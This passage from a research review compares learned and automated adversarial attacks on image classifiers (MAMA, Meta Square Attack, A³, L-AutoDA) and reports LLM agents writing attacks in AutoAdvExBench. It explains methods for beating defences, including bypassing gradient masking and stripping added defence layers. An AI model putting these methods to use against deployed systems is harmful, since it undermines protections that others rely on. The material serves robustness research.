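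It isn't clear why the two tests disagree, but PGD's fixed step of 2/255 may be too coarse late in a long run, when a pixel can only jump back and forth around a good value. A learned rule can output smaller moves, which would help on almost any classifier. When Yang and colleagues added AutoAttack's automatic step size to MAMA, robust accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points on three defences, as it would if the LSTM were already shortening its steps. They attribute this to the attack having converged, which fits the results equally well. Testing ODI with the automatic step size but no LSTM would help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that combination.

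MAMA's results on other datasets also leave open whether learned attack rules transfer. Yang and colleagues applied the LSTM trained on CIFAR-10 directly to three CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it beat AutoAttack by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 points, or one to four images. On two ImageNet classifiers the gains were 0.05 and 0.00 points. They didn't run ODI alone on these five classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 ODI alone already beat AutoAttack on some defences, so the learned rule may have contributed nothing to these gains. The results do show that the rule can run on larger images and different labels without damaging the attack.

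### Meta Square Attack on new models and datasets

Meta Square Attack provides the best evidence that a learned rule can improve attacks on models not used in its training. Yatsura and colleagues trained its controllers on one small CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet18, then attacked 16 robust classifiers from RobustBench. For each classifier and budget, they compared it with the better of Square Attack's two hand-designed schedules, which is a demanding baseline.

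The mean gain fell from 4.29 points at 500 queries to 3.87 at 1,000, 1.63 at 2,500 and 0.38 at 5,000. Gains on individual classifiers ranged from 3.1 to 5.6 points at 500 queries and from −0.1 to 1.0 at 5,000, where the only loss was one image out of the 1,000 tested.

At 5,000 queries, the gains were largest on the least robust classifiers. They ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 points on the four whose official robust accuracy is below 45%, and were at most 0.5 points on the other 12. Two of those four are ResNet-18 networks like the source, so it is hard to tell whether the rule transfers better to similar architectures or has more room to improve on weak defences.

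On two CIFAR-100 classifiers the pattern was much the same, with gains of 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries that fell to 0.1 and 0.4 at 5,000. On ImageNet the gains were smaller at first but lasted longer:

- Against a robust ResNet-18, the gain was 1.9 points at 500 queries and 1.2 at 5,000.
- Against a robust ResNet-50, it was 2.1 points at 500 queries and 2.3 at 5,000.

The controllers lose their lead on CIFAR-10 in attacks longer than the 1,000 queries of their meta-training, probably more because the fixed schedules catch up than because the controllers fail outside their training range. Their time input takes the same unfamiliar values on ImageNet, but they kept their lead there. Random search has more to do on large images, so 5,000 queries may still be a small budget on ImageNet.

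The ImageNet figures have standard errors of about 1 to 1.5 points over three runs, similar in size to the gains. One would expect errors of roughly this size if each run used a different random sample of 1,000 images. If all the attacks shared the same samples, most of that variation would cancel out when comparing them, and the gains would be more reliable than they look.

Yatsura and colleagues also attacked three undefended ImageNet classifiers, with a larger limit of 0.05 per colour value. After 500 queries, Meta Square Attack left ResNet-50 with 2.9% accuracy, compared with 8.8% for Square Attack. The learned controllers fell behind only on Inception v3, where they were ahead at 500 and 1,000 queries but slightly behind at 2,500 (2.6% accuracy against 2.3%) and at 5,000 (1.3% against 1.0%). Each 0.3-point difference is about three images, so it is weak evidence of a real failure.

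The gains were largest on targeted attacks, although the controllers were trained only on untargeted ones. With 2,500 queries, Square Attack failed to reach the chosen label on 62.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 51.5% for VGG-16. The rates for Meta Square Attack were 27.8% and 16.5%. These are percentages of all images, but images the model already misclassified are not counted as failures. The baseline was easier to beat than in the untargeted tests, because it included only Square Attack's original schedule. On the robust ImageNet classifiers, AutoAttack's schedule did better than the original at every budget, by more than 5 points at 500 queries.

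### From digits to colour photographs

ZO-LSTM did not carry over so easily. Ruan and colleagues found that it had trouble on problems where the size of a good step, relative to the estimated gradient, differed from that in meta-training. When moving it to a very different task, they multiplied its output by a constant,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{UpdateRNN}(\hat g_t)$$

and tuned $\alpha$ on the new task, just as one would tune the learning rate of SGD or Adam.

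"Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle" tests transfer by meta-training an LSTM optimiser, ZO-LSTM, to attack an MNIST classifier and then fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 attacks. Its loss curves there were comparable to those of a ZO-LSTM meta-trained on CIFAR-10. The same MNIST optimiser, again after fine-tuning, was almost as good at training a simple classifier on synthetic data as one meta-trained for that purpose. This second result is more surprising because the optimiser was updating a classifier's parameters instead of perturbing an image. It suggests that much of what the LSTM had learned was a general way of handling noisy gradient estimates.

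This is weaker evidence of rule transfer than the Meta Square Attack results because the optimiser was fine-tuned, meaning it had more meta-training on the new task before the comparison. Ruan and colleagues don't report how much it had, or how well an untrained optimiser would have done with the same amount. Like the original meta-training, fine-tuning also needs gradients for the new classifier, or estimates of them that take many queries.

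*Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gave the learned fine-tuner, which computes one perturbation for several images, a harder test. The fine-tuner was meta-trained only on MNIST tasks and then used on CIFAR-10. The paper reports no rescaling or further training. After 200 steps, the success rate on images not used to compute the perturbation was 100% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 50% against a LeNet (a small convolutional network) and 48% against a VGG-11.

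The transferred rule lost half of its success but still beat the alternatives. Against the LeNet, an ordinary learned optimiser with the same MNIST training reached 40% success, a method based on the network's internal derivatives 42%, and PGD 25%. MAML could not be used because its starting point fits only one image size. Moving to a deeper network reduced success much less than moving to a new dataset.

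The network reached 100% success on each dataset when its meta-training covered both, so its lower success after meta-training on MNIST alone was due to the training tasks and not its size. It is an open question whether a single tuned $\alpha$, as in ZO-LSTM, would have recovered some of the missing success.

### A different norm

Most of these attacks limit the largest change to any single colour value. An $\ell_2$ attack instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$, where $\delta_k$ is the change to colour value $k$. A large change to one value then leaves less for the others, so Square Attack's $\ell_2$ version has to weaken the perturbation in one square to strengthen it in another.

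Yatsura and colleagues tested the existing size controller on the $\ell_2$ attack without retraining it, against five CIFAR-10 classifiers. With uniform colours, it did slightly better than AutoAttack's schedule at 500 queries (84.1% average robust accuracy against 84.3%) and slightly worse at 5,000 (79.6% against 79.2%). The colour controller did transfer, lowering the average at 5,000 queries from 79.2% to 78.4% when added to AutoAttack's schedule. Replacing that schedule with a size controller retrained for the $\ell_2$ attack lowered the average further, to 77.5%.

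The paper reports that the complete $\ell_2$ attack improves on Square Attack's original schedule by about 3 points at every budget. Compared with AutoAttack's schedule, the five-classifier averages improve by only 0.6 points at 500 queries and 1.7 at 5,000.

Yang and colleagues also tested BMA under the $\ell_2$ norm, where it beat PGD by 0.16 and 0.25 points on two defences. They trained a new LSTM for this norm, so the experiment shows that the method works there but does not test transfer.

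### Why success rates carry over better than gradients

Multiplying a classifier's loss by 100 does not change how Meta Square Attack behaves. A square that raised the loss before still raises it, so the attack accepts the same squares and the controllers receive the same success rates. The controllers' outputs are also relative. If the size controller outputs a quarter of the available range, the square is 8 pixels wide on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 56 pixels wide on a 224-pixel ImageNet image.

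Gradients, by contrast, become 100 times larger. PGD discards their size by taking the sign, but an LSTM that receives raw gradients can respond quite differently. Take an invented rule that outputs $u = \tanh(50g)$, meta-trained on a classifier whose gradients are typically about 0.01:

| Typical gradient on the new classifier | Output $u$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | The image barely moves |
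| 0.01 | 0.46 | As in meta-training |
| 1 | 1.00 | The rule becomes PGD |

In the first row, 20 steps of size 2/255 would move a pixel by only 0.2/255 in total. A tuned $\alpha$ of about 100 could correct this. In the last row, no $\alpha$ can restore what the rule had learned, because the output is the same for all large gradients, regardless of their size. This may be why Ruan and colleagues used fine-tuning as well as rescaling.

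MAMA has some protection against both problems. A tanh at the end of its LSTM keeps each output between −1 and 1, and its training penalises outputs far from PGD's. MAMA's gains were tiny, but it never failed badly, perhaps because a rule that stays this close to PGD can't do much worse than PGD on a new target.

The $\ell_2$ results show that relative inputs are not enough for a rule to transfer. The size controller still received success rates in the $\ell_2$ attack, but a square of a given width affected the image differently, so the controller's learned response to those rates no longer suited the attack. A rule's outputs must also have the same effect on the new problem. The colour controller met this condition better because it only has to favour colours that have been working.

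### Transfers that nobody has tested

Yuan and colleagues divide defences into adversarial training, input transformation, randomisation, model ensembles and certified defences (which come with a proof of robustness). Yang and colleagues attacked only adversarially trained classifiers, so the defences that were new to MAMA were of the same type as those it was trained on. Nearly all the networks in the main comparison were also wide residual networks. It would be more informative to meta-train on adversarially trained classifiers and then attack defences that add noise or transform the input, where gradients can behave very differently. Meta Square Attack was transferred from an adversarially trained classifier to undefended ones, but not to any other kind of defence.

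All four studies attacked only convolutional networks, so it is unknown how well their rules would work against vision transformers. It is also unknown whether the two kinds of transfer can work together. An attacker could run a learned rule on a substitute model and send only the finished perturbation to the target, but none of the four studies measured how often its perturbations fool a model other than the one attacked. MAMA's meta-training rewards a higher loss on the model under attack and does not favour perturbations that also fool other models.

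## Do other automatic methods design better attacks?

Besides an update rule, an attack needs a starting point, a source of gradients and a loss function, and researchers have tried to learn or search for each of these too. Learned starting points and learned gradient estimates mostly save gradient steps or queries. The large gains in attack strength came from searching over complete attacks, and only against certain kinds of defence.

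### A learned starting perturbation

Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the idea of MAML to attacks. (They are a different group from the one behind the Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack.) Their method learns a single perturbation $v$, which the attacker adds to every image before taking one gradient step. Training computes the step on one batch of images, $B$, and measures the loss on another, $B'$:

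$$v' = v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_v L(B+v)\right), \qquad \max_v\; L(B'+v')$$

The attack's step size equals the limit of 8/255. In units of 1/255, a pixel that starts at +3 moves to +11 and is clipped to +8 if its gradient is positive, and moves to −5 if its gradient is negative.

Yuan and colleagues learned $v$ from only 100 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on seven undefended networks. One gradient step from the learned start left accuracy 7 to 21 percentage points lower than one step from the unperturbed image. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 20.3% with the learned start and 41.4% without it. A universal perturbation computed from the same 100 images, with no gradient step, left it at 45.8%. The learned start also worked on networks it was not learned on. One learned on DenseNet-121 was at most 1.1 points worse on the other six than a start learned on the target network, and on two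 of them it was better.

One gradient step is a weak baseline, though. Ten steps of PGD normally fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image, so the learned start probably saves steps without finding adversarial examples that PGD would miss. The experiments include no defended classifiers. A single learned start also can't make repeated runs differ, which is the purpose of MAMA's output-diversified starts.

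### A learned gradient estimate

*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a convolutional network for black-box attacks that predicts the gradient of the attack loss from an image. This network can supply a gradient without any queries, whereas ZO-LSTM has to estimate one before every step.

Meta-training uses images paired with their gradients on several known classifiers, and each classifier is one task. Like MAML, it searches for weights that adapt quickly to a new task. Every fifth step on CIFAR-10, the attack uses two queries per value to measure the gradient for 500 colour values, then fine-tunes the network on the results. At the other steps, it uses the gradients the network predicts.

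The table compares this attack with AutoZOOM, the baseline that used the fewest queries in each of these tests.

| Target | Learned, success | Learned, queries | AutoZOOM, success | AutoZOOM, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 100% | 749 | 100% | 2,412 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 94% | 1,583 | 100% | 3,112 |
| Tiny ImageNet, any wrong label | 99% | 3,278 | 100% | 8,904 |
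| Tiny ImageNet, chosen label | 54% | 11,498 | 87% | 53,778 |

Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and the target there is a VGG-19. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that the saving in queries is greatest when the attacker wants the model to output a chosen label. But the success rate also fell most in that setting. If the averages cover only successful attempts, an attack that fails on difficult images will seem to need fewer queries.

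Much of the saving comes from the hand-designed schedule of measuring a few values and reusing the result. Compared with an untrained network that the attack fine-tunes in the same way, meta-training raised the success rate by 7% and cut queries by 30% on average. In a separate MNIST test, a network trained on one classifier's gradients succeeded more often than an untrained one but needed more queries (1,899 compared with 1,721). Training on several classifiers reduced this to about 1,100, even when their gradients were estimated from queries. The predictor also worked across datasets, and needed only 8 to 12% more queries when moved between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet if any wrong label counted as success.

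### Generating the perturbation in one pass

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, removed the optimisation run altogether. They trained a network to turn an image $x$ directly into an adversarial example $x'$ with a chosen label $t$, by minimising

$$\beta\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \|f(x') - r_t(f(x))\|_2$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities, and $r_t$ raises the probability of label $t$ to 1.5 times the highest one, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $t$ is the third label, the desired output is about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. Keeping the other labels in their original order should require smaller changes to the image.

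Once trained, the network needs no gradients or queries. However, each network handles only one target label, and its weights have to store how the classifier responds to every kind of image. On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained 20 networks with between 3 million and 234 million parameters, covering four target labels. Each network took hours to train, while the classifier took weeks. Networks that redrew the whole image succeeded on 57 to 92% of test images. Those that only added a perturbation reached 43 to 86% on three of the labels but almost never made the classifier output the fourth, "volcano". These networks had mostly learned to add the same pattern whatever the image.

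These generators transferred poorly. On MNIST, they made the classifier used in training output the chosen label on 82.5% of images, but the rate was only 15.7% for another classifier with the same architecture and different initial weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rate on a classifier not used in training to about 35%. A learned update rule avoids this problem because it receives gradients from each new target. Yang and colleagues also report that their LSTM produced stronger attacks than convolutional generators.

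### Searching over complete attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each one by hand, and concluded that such tailoring can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) then automated part of this tailoring.

The tool A³ starts from a library of eight existing attacks, including PGD and Square Attack, and varies their settings and loss functions. It can also compute the perturbation on an altered copy of the classifier, with a layer removed or a layer's derivative replaced by an approximation. The perturbation counts as successful only if it fools the original classifier.

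A³ first tries each alteration with a standard attack and keeps the best. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, using earlier results to choose later combinations. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It then searches for a second attack on the images on which the first failed, and then a third. This took between 40 minutes and 26 hours per defence on one GPU.

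Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defences. On ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did, and by as much as 50.8 points more. On five adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, the results ranged from 0.08 points better to 0.02 points worse. On one of the five, HYDRA, A³ did slightly worse than both AutoAttack and MAMA.

In the most informative comparison, they added extra defences to two existing classifiers. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

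| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Same, with image compression and distorted scores | 60.72 | 60.04 |
| Same, with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Weak classifier | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Same, with image compression and distorted scores | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| Same, with random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 |

When tested with AutoAttack, the weak classifier seems to become 10 points more robust with compression and distorted scores. When A³ removed the distortion and approximated the compression, there was almost no added robustness.

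Some of the largest gains needed much more computation. On one defence, A³ beat AutoAttack by 1.35 points with its usual time limit. A longer limit raised the gain to 47.21 points, but the attack ran for 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. On the adversarially trained classifiers, the attacks A³ found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but searching for an attack and running it once took longer than running AutoAttack.

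### Attacks written by language models

A³ can only combine components that people have already written. In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 write a new one for an attack that receives only the classifier's predicted label. The attack starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong and moves towards the original image, keeping each move that brings it closer while the label stays wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote the function that proposes the moves.

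The search ran for 20 generations of 10 functions. In each generation, prompts asked the model to combine two functions or slightly modify one, and the search kept those that ended closest to the original image after 8,000 queries. It scored each function on only eight images, so evaluating 200 functions takes about 13 million queries. The best function was

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + s\left(d + \frac{d}{N}\right) + s\left(n + \frac{s\,n}{N}\right)$$

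where $x$ is the current image, $d$ points from it to the original, $n$ is random noise, $s$ is an adaptive step size and $N$ is the larger of the lengths of $d$ and $n$. On a CIFAR-10 image, $N$ is about 55, so the terms divided by $N$ change the move by less than 2%. The evolved function is therefore almost the same as $x + s(d+n)$, a small move towards the original plus noise. A hand-designed rule, taken from an earlier system called AutoDA, adjusts $s$ so that about a quarter of the moves succeed.

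After 10,000 queries, this attack had found a sufficiently small perturbation for 80.3% of 1,000 test images, compared with 65.5% for the older Boundary Attack. But after 5,000 queries, it had succeeded on only 0.5%, compared with 26.2% for the Boundary Attack. The search had scored attacks only on their results after 8,000 queries, so it did not select for early progress. Guo and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump, which they describe as state of the art, but it succeeded on only 24.6% of images. Since HopSkipJump did so much worse than the older Boundary Attack, its settings may not have suited the test.

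Searches for attack algorithms still seem uncommon. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* that evolutionary methods in attacks and defences mainly search for things like perturbations, prompts, training data and network architectures.

Language models can also tailor attacks to individual defences, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published defences and asked them to write attacks. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11. It ran 31 of the defences in the required form, obtained derivatives for 22, and got a one-step attack to work on 13. On 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Attacks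 cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The success rates are out of date because much stronger models are now available, but the stages at which the agents failed are still informative.

### Hidden gradients

Carlini and colleagues found that obtaining usable gradients was often the hardest step. A defence can block gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust (gradient masking). For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A pixel at 0.53 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero. But an attacker who may change the pixel by 0.03 can raise it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

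When rounding makes all the gradients zero, no update rule can recover a direction from them. A coordinate-wise LSTM would make the same move for every pixel, whatever the image. The attacker can instead ignore the rounding when computing derivatives, much as MAMA's meta-training treats the projection. Other defences require a different loss. One defence in the A³ tests rejects images on which the classifier seems too confident. A³ succeeded against it with a fairly weak version of PGD that avoided overconfident predictions, whereas a rule trained to maximise the loss might trigger the detector more often.

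This helps explain why A³ made large gains where a better update rule probably could not. It doesn't explain MAMA's small gains, because Yang and colleagues deliberately tested only adversarially trained classifiers, on which ordinary gradient attacks already work well. A³ gained almost nothing on such classifiers either. This is weaker evidence that little room for improvement remains, because every attack A³ found for them was a variation of AutoAttack's version of PGD.

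Random defences may be an exception. If a defence rotates each image by a random angle, the gradients are noisy but still useful, and an attacker can average several of them before each step. An LSTM might instead learn to average over successive steps, as ZO-LSTM seems to do, but nobody appears to have tested this against random defences.

### Combining the methods

A learned update rule can be combined with these methods. Yang and colleagues already use their rule with different losses and starting points. A learned rule could also start from a learned perturbation, or use the gradients that Du and colleagues' network predicts. A³ accepts new attacks in its library, so it could select a learned rule whenever that rule beats PGD on the altered classifier.

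However, the gains might not be additive. Once A³ has removed a layer that hides the gradients, the remaining model may be an ordinary classifier, on which the success of different update rules differs by only a few images in 10,000. Changing the loss or approximating a derivative also changes the size of the gradients, which can make a learned rule perform worse if it was meta-trained on gradients of a different size.

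Meta-learning could also guide the search itself. A³ starts from scratch on every defence, and Yao and colleagues suggest letting it learn across models. It could then first try the losses and alterations that worked on similar defences, and finish in less than the nine to thirteen hours it took on each adversarially trained classifier.
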